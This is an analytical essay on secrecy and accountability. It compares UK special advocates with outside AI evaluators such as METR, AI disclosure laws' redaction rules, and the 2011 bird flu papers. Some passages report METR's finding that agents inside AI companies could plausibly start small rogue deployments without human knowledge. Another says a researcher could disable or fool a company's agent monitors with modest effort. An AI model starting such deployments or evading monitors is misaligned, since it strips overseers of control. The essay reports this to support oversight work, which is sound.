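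Ouseley found that the 2013 Act was meeting its aims and that most of the fears voiced in Parliament had not come true, though he made 20 recommendations. Special advocates were less satisfied. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced a joint submission from 33 who, between them, had experience of every case under the Act. By April 2024, the government had not responded to Ouseley's report of 17 months earlier, and special advocates were on a pay scale dating from 2001. That month, 25 of them told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they were most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

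The government responded six weeks later. It promised more training, an office in Belfast and a searchable database of closed judgments. Advocates had needed the database because they had to rely on colleagues' memories to find relevant judgments. The government also agreed that advocates should be able to file their own secret grounds of challenge, but it would not let them attend settlement talks, which it said dealt mainly with open matters. Angus McCullough, one of the most experienced special advocates, told the Law Gazette that the government had accepted some key recommendations without committing to timing or concrete steps. In *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024), he said he would return only if the government carried out Ouseley's recommendations.

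### The government opens an advocate's safe

The *Al-Libi* case concerns a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay who says that British intelligence agencies sent questions for the CIA to put to him under torture. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had earlier acted for Abu Zubaydah, another CIA detainee, whose similar claim the government settled in July 2025. She still had the secret papers from that case and used them to argue that the agencies should search for and disclose more in this one. In December the judge ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure.

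On 20 January 2026 three government employees went to the special advocate's chambers while she was out. One belonged to the legal team opposing her in the case. A clerk let them in, and they opened her safe, removed the Zubaydah files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. Less than an hour earlier, a security officer had emailed her to say they were coming. She replied that she did not agree to them removing any notes made by special advocates, but the officer had already left and did not see her message. Lawyers at the intelligence agencies had meanwhile discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

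Chamberlain found that the search was not unlawful and that the agencies had a genuine security reason for wanting the papers back. But he found no basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. She had twice asked the government to collect papers from the earlier case, and its lawyers had attended hearings where she was plainly using them. He called it "glaringly inappropriate" for a member of the opposing team to look through her safe. The government apologised, returned the papers and promised new rules for handling such material.

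The independent office that supports special advocates had not protected her. It is part of the government's legal department, and one of its staff took part in the search. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court had accepted that this office operated separately from the government's other lawyers, and one judge expected any breach to be discovered at once. This breach was discovered quickly, but only after the government had taken her papers.

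The episode also shows that a special advocate can have an advantage over the affected person. Toney could compare al-Libi's case with Zubaydah's secret file, which al-Libi could not have done himself. Advocates have used knowledge from one case to catch the government withholding evidence in another. Chamberlain ruled that they now need permission from the court or the government to use closed documents this way, though he said he would certainly have given it to Toney.

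### Whether an advocate can make up for a thin gist

Ouseley, writing as a High Court judge, said that special advocates' cross-examination could usually deal with the reliability of evidence, contradictions within it and possible innocent explanations. Without instructions, however, they could not supply new facts that contradicted the case, or an explanation that had not occurred to them.

In an invented example, a judge initially sees a 10% chance that a man attended a training camp, and treats anything above 15% as reasonable suspicion. A secret report is nine times as likely if he attended as if he did not, which raises the chance to 50%. His advocate then shows that the source may be worthless, and the ratio falls from nine to about 2.3, as it did for the doubtful witness in the Moussaoui example. This lowers the chance to about 21%, which is still enough for an order.

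If the man knew the dates, he might find payroll records showing that he was at work in Birmingham. Finding records that were 20 times as likely to exist if he had not attended would lower the probability that he attended to about 1%. The advocate's work cuts the probability by more than half, which is not enough to change the decision. The records could change it, but the man has no reason to look for them until someone tells him the dates. An evaluator such as METR could likewise miss a flaw in a redacted safety test if only an outside specialist would recognise it.

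Ansari's case includes a real but minor error of this kind. An officer had written "Hamas" in the space for membership of a known group on a police risk assessment. Ansari could see at once that this was wrong. According to Computer Weekly's *Police wrongly identified solicitor Fahad Ansari as Hamas member* (2026), the officer said that nobody else involved in the stop had seen the note and that he had meant to write that Ansari was a solicitor for Hamas. A special advocate would probably have caught the mistake too, because Ansari's work for Hamas was public knowledge.

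AF's case is a better test, because the same man faced both open and secret allegations. When the government named the extremists he was alleged to have links with, he showed that the links were innocent. The judge found that the rest of the open case did not give reasonable grounds for suspicion. Neither AF nor his advocates could rebut the secret case in the same way. Ouseley, who heard the case in 2007, had thought the advocates' work gave AF enough protection. A year later another judge found that they had done everything reasonably possible and that it had been ineffective.

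AF may still have had no answer to the secret allegations. The second judge was sure that no challenge to one part of the secret case could have succeeded. After the House of Lords ruled that AF must be told more, the government revoked his control order instead of telling him.

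## What outside evaluators are allowed to publish

The UK government lost its control order against AF because it kept information secret, but an AI company that prefers not to disclose something to the public may face no similar consequence. Any of the four companies METR assessed for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

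### The pilot with four companies

METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, in which it concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

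The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits after they commented. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. Sato defended that kind of review for the GPT-5 evaluation because METR had not intended the evaluation as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR wrote that the pilot, too, "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It explained that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had affected its choices. It let companies leave silently and set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

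Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. It would slant the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, though the pressure METR describes does encourage that. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss for readers, because someone deciding whether to trust one of the four companies learns mainly what was true of the group.

METR was less guarded with its supporters. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, and said METR had been able to bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The two accounts are compatible, because METR may have seen enough to reach a sound conclusion even if the public can't hold anyone accountable for it.

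### The silent exit

A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose 100 companies join such a scheme and 30 of them have serious safety problems. Fifteen of those 30 withdraw after reading their private reports. Seven of the 70 sound companies also withdraw, for unrelated reasons such as legal worries or a lack of staff time.

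| Group | Companies | With serious problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that joined | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Those in the public report | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| Those that withdrew | 22 | 15 | 68% |

Even if every statement in the public report were accurate, a reader who took the 78 companies as typical would underestimate the problem by more than a third. The reader also wouldn't learn that the other 22 left, which is the most informative fact about them. If companies had to commit before METR reported to them, the published group would probably be more typical, although a company that already knew it had a problem could still decline to take part.

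Outsiders cannot tell whether any company withdrew from the real pilot, so they cannot tell whether a withdrawal affected its conclusions. If a fifth company had shared a more capable model and then withdrawn, agents at the other four could still plausibly start small rogue deployments, but METR's reassuring finding that agents could not make such deployments robust might not hold for the whole industry.

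Silence about who took part is also unfair to companies that have done nothing wrong. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has piloted frontier risk assessments with, but Amazon is not in the May report. The list may well refer to other work, and METR may never have invited Amazon to join this pilot. If METR had announced the participants at the start, readers would know whether Amazon was one of them.

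### What readers can infer from a redaction summary statement

METR puts a redaction summary statement near the top of its recent reports, describing what the company could remove from METR's text and whether the removals mattered. This statement is separate from METR's verdict on redactions in the company's risk report, since a company might redact nothing from its own report but much of METR's review of it.

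METR's wording has varied, and small differences affect what a reader can conclude.

| Publication | METR's statement, in short | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No further redactions were important to its conclusions, except where noted | Any unmarked redaction seemed minor to METR | How many there were, and whether they would matter to someone else |
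| Review of the misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions | The public has METR's review almost as METR wrote it | Whether METR wrote more cautiously because Anthropic had a veto |
| Review of the automated research chapter, November 2026 | The text describes every important redaction | METR's conclusions may depend on hidden evidence, and the text will indicate where | What that evidence is |
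| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence | The conclusions are largely METR's expert judgment | Whether another expert would read the evidence the same way |

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not think these justified a "qualified" statement, meaning one in which it acknowledges an important redaction. Readers could therefore wrongly take the May statement to mean that the companies removed very little.

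Minor details can add up if they all point the same way. Take the reader who puts the chance of danger at 3.6% and would act at 10%. Suppose a company removes seven independent details, each 1.2 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. None would look important alone, but together they are about 3.6 times as likely if the model is dangerous, and seeing them all would raise the reader's estimate to 11.7%. Real details usually overlap, so the combined effect would be smaller. An evaluator should still judge the removed details together, as the Ninth Circuit did with the evidence prosecutors had withheld from Seda.

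The October statement is the cleanest of the four, but it covers the narrowest review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they did not check the company's account against other evidence, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, and readers can be fairly confident that they have the whole review. METR investigated much more for its November assessment but could publish a smaller share of what it found. Ranking the two by number of redactions would therefore wrongly suggest that the October reviewers examined Anthropic more closely.

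METR also showed Anthropic's influence on its review of the February 2026 chapter on automated research by publishing both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR expected Anthropic to make certain revisions to the public chapter, and promised to update the review again if the revisions materially affected its opinions. Readers can compare the two versions to see which criticisms METR dropped and judge whether Anthropic had answered them.

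### From a veto to a right to redact

Anthropic could still have blocked the October review entirely. How much a veto reduces the value of a favourable review depends on how the evaluator responds to it.

Suppose METR would agree with a company's safety claim in 90% of cases where the model is safe and in 30% of cases where it is dangerous. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous should lower that to 3.6% after seeing METR agree. Now suppose the company vetoes half of the unfavourable reviews. A published agreement is still equally strong evidence of safety, because the company never blocks a favourable review, so the reader should still end up at 3.6%.

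If METR anticipates the veto and softens half of its unfavourable reviews until they read as agreement, it agrees in 95% of safe cases and 65% of dangerous ones, and its agreement lowers the reader's estimate only to 7.1%. The threat of a veto can therefore make a published endorsement less informative than the company's use of the veto does.

A veto mostly distorts what readers conclude when no review appears. In the version without softening, a reader who knew that METR had reviewed a model but that no review had appeared should raise the estimate from 10% to 44%, while a reader who didn't know about the review would stay at 10%.

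The terms for outside evaluators changed in the autumn. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 14 October METR set out its approach to risk assessment. According to METR's November review, the new terms let it disclose whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information.

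A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the promised access. Anthropic wrote that it would let evaluators see information it could not publish and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

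Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions, but it kept a narrower power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. For the November assessment, METR wrote that this power covered any non-public information. A company with that right can keep almost any of the evidence from being published.

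The new terms are better for readers because they let METR publish its conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research and warn readers how much of the evidence was missing. Anthropic could have blocked any such conclusion under the old terms. The change helped readers less if they distrust METR's judgment.

### Payment, access and personal ties

Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. It refuses payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its donors include foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million over six months of 2026,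 so it could probably survive a dispute with any one company.

METR calls its free use of companies' models "significant". Bot Mutiny reported that METR used the models mostly for data analysis in the November assessment, but METR also relies on free use for its general research and engineering. METR is well funded, so losing free use would be an inconvenience. It would be far worse to lose access to internal models and staff, which METR needs for this kind of assessment.

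Evaluators with employee-like access find it harder to stay operationally independent. The METR team works in Anthropic's offices and on Anthropic's equipment. An evaluator who keeps notes on the company's machines has to trust the company with them, though nothing suggests that Anthropic would search METR's files as British officials searched Rachel Toney's safe.

Interviews raise a similar problem, because Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests. If 10% of a company's staff had a serious concern, interviews with fifteen randomly chosen employees would have about a 79% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the company has to approve each interview, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 79%. An evaluator could help readers by stating how it chose interviewees and how many requests the company refused.

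SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and thinks the same rule might require METR to do so.

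Gyges is right that Amodei's comparison with banking fails on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. But an evaluator without authority can still give the public accurate information, and METR has criticised Anthropic, for example in its May review of the chapter on automated research. METR also published the findings of one of its researchers, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its systems for monitoring AI agents and could disable or fool them with modest effort. These cases are evidence against the idea that METR suppresses whatever would embarrass Anthropic, but they don't show how many other criticisms it softened.

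In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some evaluators had also come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and in which many people worry about catastrophic risk from AI. If those ties bias an evaluator, they are more likely to make it too alarmed than too friendly to a company. Seeing more of the evidence would help readers who fear either bias.

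More evaluators would also help. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) treated the new access as raising questions about independent oversight and transparency. Two organisations with different personal ties and funders could answer some of those questions if they examined the same evidence and agreed. They would answer fewer if Anthropic gave each a separate subject.

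### Taking the access or holding out for better terms

METR's main argument for accepting limits on what it could publish is that it would usually have had no access otherwise. The May pilot was voluntary, and the companies that joined let METR study their best internal models and gave it unpublished information. METR thanked them for allowing more editorial independence than before. The terms improved after METR showed it could handle sensitive material.

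That last point depends on companies trusting METR with their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reasonably cite such incidents when asking to limit what an evaluator stores or publishes. But strict secrecy inside METR also has a drawback for readers, because fewer colleagues can question a conclusion before METR publishes it.

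The opposing argument is that an evaluator lends its reputation to whatever it publishes, and most readers will notice its name but not the terms it worked under. A company can benefit from METR's endorsement while withholding the evidence someone would need to dispute it. When special advocates refused new appointments in 2024, the UK government made concessions within weeks. METR would have less leverage if it refused to take part, because an AI company can publish a risk report without METR, while a UK court needs a special advocate before it can fairly hear secret evidence.

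In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), giving her own views and not METR's, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for anyone to certify a company as safe. She adds that companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify, so an evaluator who publishes only a verdict gives outsiders little to work with. She thinks evaluators negotiating with companies should prioritize being able to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could make the difficult scientific judgments themselves.

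She gives three reasons. Competitors could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists who gain less than company employees from faster AI development could join the debate over standards. Other people could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. The third reason is the most relevant to redaction, because a careless evaluator can publish the same one-line endorsement as a careful one.

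METR came close to this standard in August 2026, when it investigated an AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It published a detailed account of its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can, but she would have trouble saying the same of the November assessment. The difference suggests that evidence transparency is most achievable on subjects with lower commercial stakes. An incident that is over may be easier to describe openly than a company's current research methods, so METR did not necessarily negotiate worse terms in November.

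Cotra's proposal could also reduce what evaluators see, because a company that expects an evaluator to publish nearly everything will share less. A verdict based on extensive access might be more accurate than one that outsiders can fully check but is based on little evidence. She accepts that evaluators will have to agree to some redactions to protect intellectual property.

Companies could give evaluators better terms without revealing technical information. They could let METR name them as participants at the start, state that they withdrew, or report how many requests they refused. Anthropic has already given up much of its ability to leave silently by announcing METR's presence, since people would now notice if the reports stopped. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise with several companies in late 2026, and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what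 companies disclose to the evaluator and to the public. It could start by publishing the list of participants before it sends any of them a private report. Some companies might then decline to join, but readers would know which participants' results were missing.

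## What AI disclosure laws require of a redaction

Unlike voluntary assessments such as METR's pilot, which a company can leave, disclosure laws are binding. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one that requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety documents and lets them redact those documents on certain grounds. The three redaction clauses are worded almost identically. They limit what a developer may hide but set no minimum for what a reader must still be able to work out.

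### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model they release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the results.

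Under SB 53, a developer may make only redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Anthropic's voluntary policy allows for further reasons. The difference could matter for a passage like the one in the Opus 4.6 report that METR found was only commercially sensitive. The law would require a developer to show that such a passage was a trade secret or find another ground for redacting it.

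The developer must also describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. "Character" presumably means the kind of information that is missing, since otherwise the word would add nothing to "justification". A footnote that reads only "intellectual property protection" probably falls short, because it gives a justification without saying what kind of information was removed. But the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer could argue that even naming the kind of information would reveal some of what the redaction protects.

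SB 53 requires the developer to keep the redacted information for five years. The law gives nobody outside the developer a standing right to read it, but the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit, perhaps after an accident, and compare it with what the developer told the public.

All these duties apply to redactions, so a developer can avoid them by leaving information out. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and the developer chooses what to include in them. This clause does not require the developer to mark, explain or keep a fact that was never in the summary.

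The public gets even less information about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer could therefore describe a dispute like the one over how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in a confidential summary to the state, and the public would not learn of it under this law.

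An earlier draft of the bill, amended in committee, would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires only that large developers describe how they use third parties and how much outside evaluators were involved.

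### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill amending it, *A. 9449*, has the same grounds for redaction, duty to describe redactions and five-year retention period as California's law.

The amendment seems to have reduced regulators' access. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a law firm's guide written before the amendments, told developers to expect that regulators could get unredacted material on request. The amended text does not include that right. Instead, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive confidential summaries of internal-use risk, as in California, but in New York the office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly.

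The office could make up for this by using its power to write rules implementing the Act. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require a developer to state whether a withheld test result pointed towards danger or away from it. California's emergency office has no comparable power over what developers publish.

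The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The law firm Cooley's commentary, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

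The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the audit requirement, including its redaction clause and its ban on misleading statements. An auditor should therefore compare the full and public versions, decide whether each redaction was necessary and properly described, and report any material deviation. No other US law covered here gives an outsider that job. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, or whether a reader of the public version would think it is.

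The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer has to hire an auditor every year, so it could replace a strict one with a more lenient one without breaking either rule.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The developer can therefore redact parts of a report that assesses, among other things, whether the developer has redacted too much. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access, the developer can still make the permitted redactions. Yet the Act exempts any unredacted audit report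 they hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected them to receive some.

Readers should still learn more than they do now, because the audit report must describe the method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. A developer could redact these parts only on one of the listed grounds, and would have to explain why.

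### The EU Code and the White House accord

The European Union relies more on a regulator who reads the full text. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. In that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also report to the office on each model, and the office must keep what they send confidential.

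Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commercial exception is broader than California's, but it harms oversight less because the AI Office can read the material withheld from the public.

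The US federal government has no equivalent reader. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

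Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the six companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January. The auditors will start before the standards are due. They have no deadline for finishing, and none of the commitments Stan lists covers what they may read or publish, so an auditor could see everything and report only to the board.

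### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who decides what to redact | Who outside the company sees the full text | Test of what readers can still conclude | If a redaction is unjustified or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Nobody routinely | None | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody routinely | None, though the state office could make further rules | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
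| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, including in the audit report | The auditor, from 2028 | None | The auditor should report it; fines as in New York |
| EU Code | The developer, for the public summary | The AI Office | Indirect: the developer publishes what is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The AI Office can pursue it under the AI Act |
| White House accord | No rule in the December commitments | An auditor, with unspecified access | None | No legal penalty |

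In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. By comparison, a US prosecutor who offers an inadequate substitute for classified evidence can lose the case.

Smaller developers face even less pressure to comply. The rules on redaction and misleading statements cover anyone who trains a large enough model, but the fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

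### One withheld test under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer releases a model in 2028 after testing whether novices could complete a difficult laboratory step in growing a dangerous virus. With the model's help, 12 of 20 succeeded, compared with 4 of 20 who had only a search engine. The company thinks the overall risk is low because its filters block such requests, and it wants to withhold the test result. The table shows what each set of rules would require it to publish.

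| Rules | What the public version would have to include |
|---|---|
| California and New York | A note such as "Result of a biological weapons test, withheld for public safety" |
| Illinois | The same note, and later a redacted audit report that may comment on it |
| EU Code | A high-level description of the results, if the developer has to publish a summary |
| White House accord | Nothing |

A stricter reading of the state laws would require more. Large developers must summarise the results of their risk assessments, and they can remove only what they need to. The company has good reason to hide the laboratory step and the method. But it could probably reveal, without endangering anyone, that the model gave novices substantial help, so on this reading the note would have to say so.

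The company might reply that such a sentence would itself be dangerous, because attackers would learn from it that trying to get past the filters was worth the effort. This concern is reasonable if the filters are weak, but then the company's grounds for calling the risk low are weak too, and readers have a stronger claim to know about the result.

The choice of wording can change a reader's decision. The reader in the worked example puts the chance of danger at 3.6% after reading the published evidence and would act at 10%. Suppose a dangerous model would produce an alarming result 60% of the time, and a safe model 10% of the time. Suppose also that the company would withhold 90% of alarming results for public safety, but only 30% of reassuring ones because they are less hazardous to publish.

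The company would then withhold the result in 66% of cases where the model is dangerous and 36% of cases where it is safe. The note is therefore about 1.8 times as likely if the model is dangerous, and a reader who knows the company's habits should raise the estimate to 6.4%. That is still below 10%, so the reader wouldn't act. A sentence saying that the result was alarming and roughly how strong the evidence was would raise the estimate to 18.2%. If the company's summary never mentioned the test, the reader's estimate would stay at 3.6%.

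So a developer can comply with the narrower reading of the law and leave this reader on the wrong side of the threshold.

### When a redacted document is misleading

All three state laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Of all their provisions, this ban comes closest to protecting readers' conclusions, because whether a statement is misleading depends on what readers conclude from it.

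In the example, the company would clearly break this rule if it wrote that its tests had found no meaningful help for novices. It would be in a stronger position if it wrote only that it judged the overall risk to be low. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company believes its filters work. A lawyer for the state could argue that "low" is misleading when the company has hidden its most worrying result, but would have to show that the company's judgment was unreasonable or insincere.

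Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would be even harder to challenge, because it matched the company's best estimate. A ban on misleading statements works best against claims that the hidden evidence contradicts, and does little about claims that are accurate but vague.

Someone also has to notice that a statement is misleading, and the public can't do that if the evidence against it is blacked out. In Illinois, the auditor could notice. Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents are also likely to have read the full text. In California and Illinois, they can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. The amended RAISE Act doesn't protect employees this way, so New York depends more on what its new office asks for.

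### Whether the grounds are too broad

The necessity requirement is less strict in practice than it looks, because the developer applies it first and often nobody else checks the result. Trade secret redactions are the hardest to check. A critic can fairly object that allowing them lets a company withhold evidence it relies on, as Anthropic did with some details of training in its pilot report.

The "public safety" ground could also be read broadly. A company that considers faster AI progress dangerous could use it to withhold anything that might help other developers speed up, even information that does not qualify as a trade secret. None of the three laws clearly rules this out.

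Developers can answer that they know best which details would help a competitor or an attacker, and that each additional reader increases the chance of a leak. Legislators accepted part of this argument. In California, they found that releasing incident reports and assessments of internal use to the public could threaten public safety, and they exempted both from the public records law. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch", much narrower than the bill the governor had vetoed the year before. Stricter redaction rules might have reduced support for the bill.

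The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit publication but a weaker reason to stop a single regulator or auditor from reading the full text. The EU Code and the Illinois law both allow such access under confidentiality rules. Neither requires the regulator or auditor to tell the public, as METR does in its reviews, whether the redactions would have changed its view of the risk.

It may be some time before anyone learns how these clauses work in practice. New York's rules have not yet taken effect, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office and attorney general must publish annual reports with anonymised information about safety incidents and employees' complaints. Neither report has to cover how often developers redacted their documents or whether any official compared a public version with the unredacted text.

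## Warning of a danger while withholding the method: bird flu in 2011 and cryptography in 2026

A researcher who discovers a new danger may be unable to prove it exists without showing others how to cause it. Leaving out the method protects the public, but people still have to decide how worried to be and what to do. US officials and two scientific journals faced this problem in 2011 over bird flu experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI faced it in December 2026, after finding weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. A developer that redacts a test result for public safety faces much the same problem.

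### Publishing the findings without the methods

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each made a virus, derived from H5N1 bird flu, that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from one person to another. The experiments suggested that it could become able to spread more readily between people.

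Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both groups, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. This panel of outside experts advises on research that someone could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings and their importance for public health, but leave out the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work.

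The board could only advise. The journals held the papers back, but they wanted the government to find a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. Laboratories that monitored bird flu in poultry, for example, could have looked for the same mutations in wild viruses.

Nobody found a workable way to share the full papers only with selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified in many countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating and whose governments were supplying the virus samples. Each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. US export controls, which exempt research that anyone can read, might also have applied to a paper that only selected foreigners could see. In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and favoured publishing both papers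 in full after a delay.

### How deadly the airborne virus seemed

Meanwhile, the public had only a partial account. Fouchier had told a reporter for *Science* that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In January 2012 the *New York Times* warned in an editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday" that the virus could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. H5N1 had killed most of the people known to have caught it, and many readers concluded that the new virus, which could spread through the air, would be just as deadly.

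Fouchier corrected this impression at a meeting in Washington in late February. The ferrets that died had received a large dose of virus directly into the windpipe. Those that caught it through the air became ill but survived, and the virus spread less easily than ordinary seasonal flu. His published paper reported that six ferrets caught the virus through the air and none died. Kawaoka's virus did not kill any ferrets.

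If the airborne virus had killed 60% of the ferrets it infected, there would have been only a 0.4% chance that all six animals in this small sample survived. But six survivors are still consistent with a death rate as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a virus that ferrets survive might kill people. The result should have made readers much less sure that the virus was extremely lethal, but it should not have convinced them that the virus was mild.

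The sentence "none of the ferrets infected through the air died" would not have helped anyone make the virus, and the board's advice allowed the journals to print it. But the journals published neither full nor shortened papers while the argument over the methods continued, so other scientists couldn't look up how the ferrets had died. Secrecy probably made the risk look larger for several months, though it was not the only cause. Fouchier's own early descriptions were alarming, and the board members still thought the work exceptionally dangerous after reading both papers.

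### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's.

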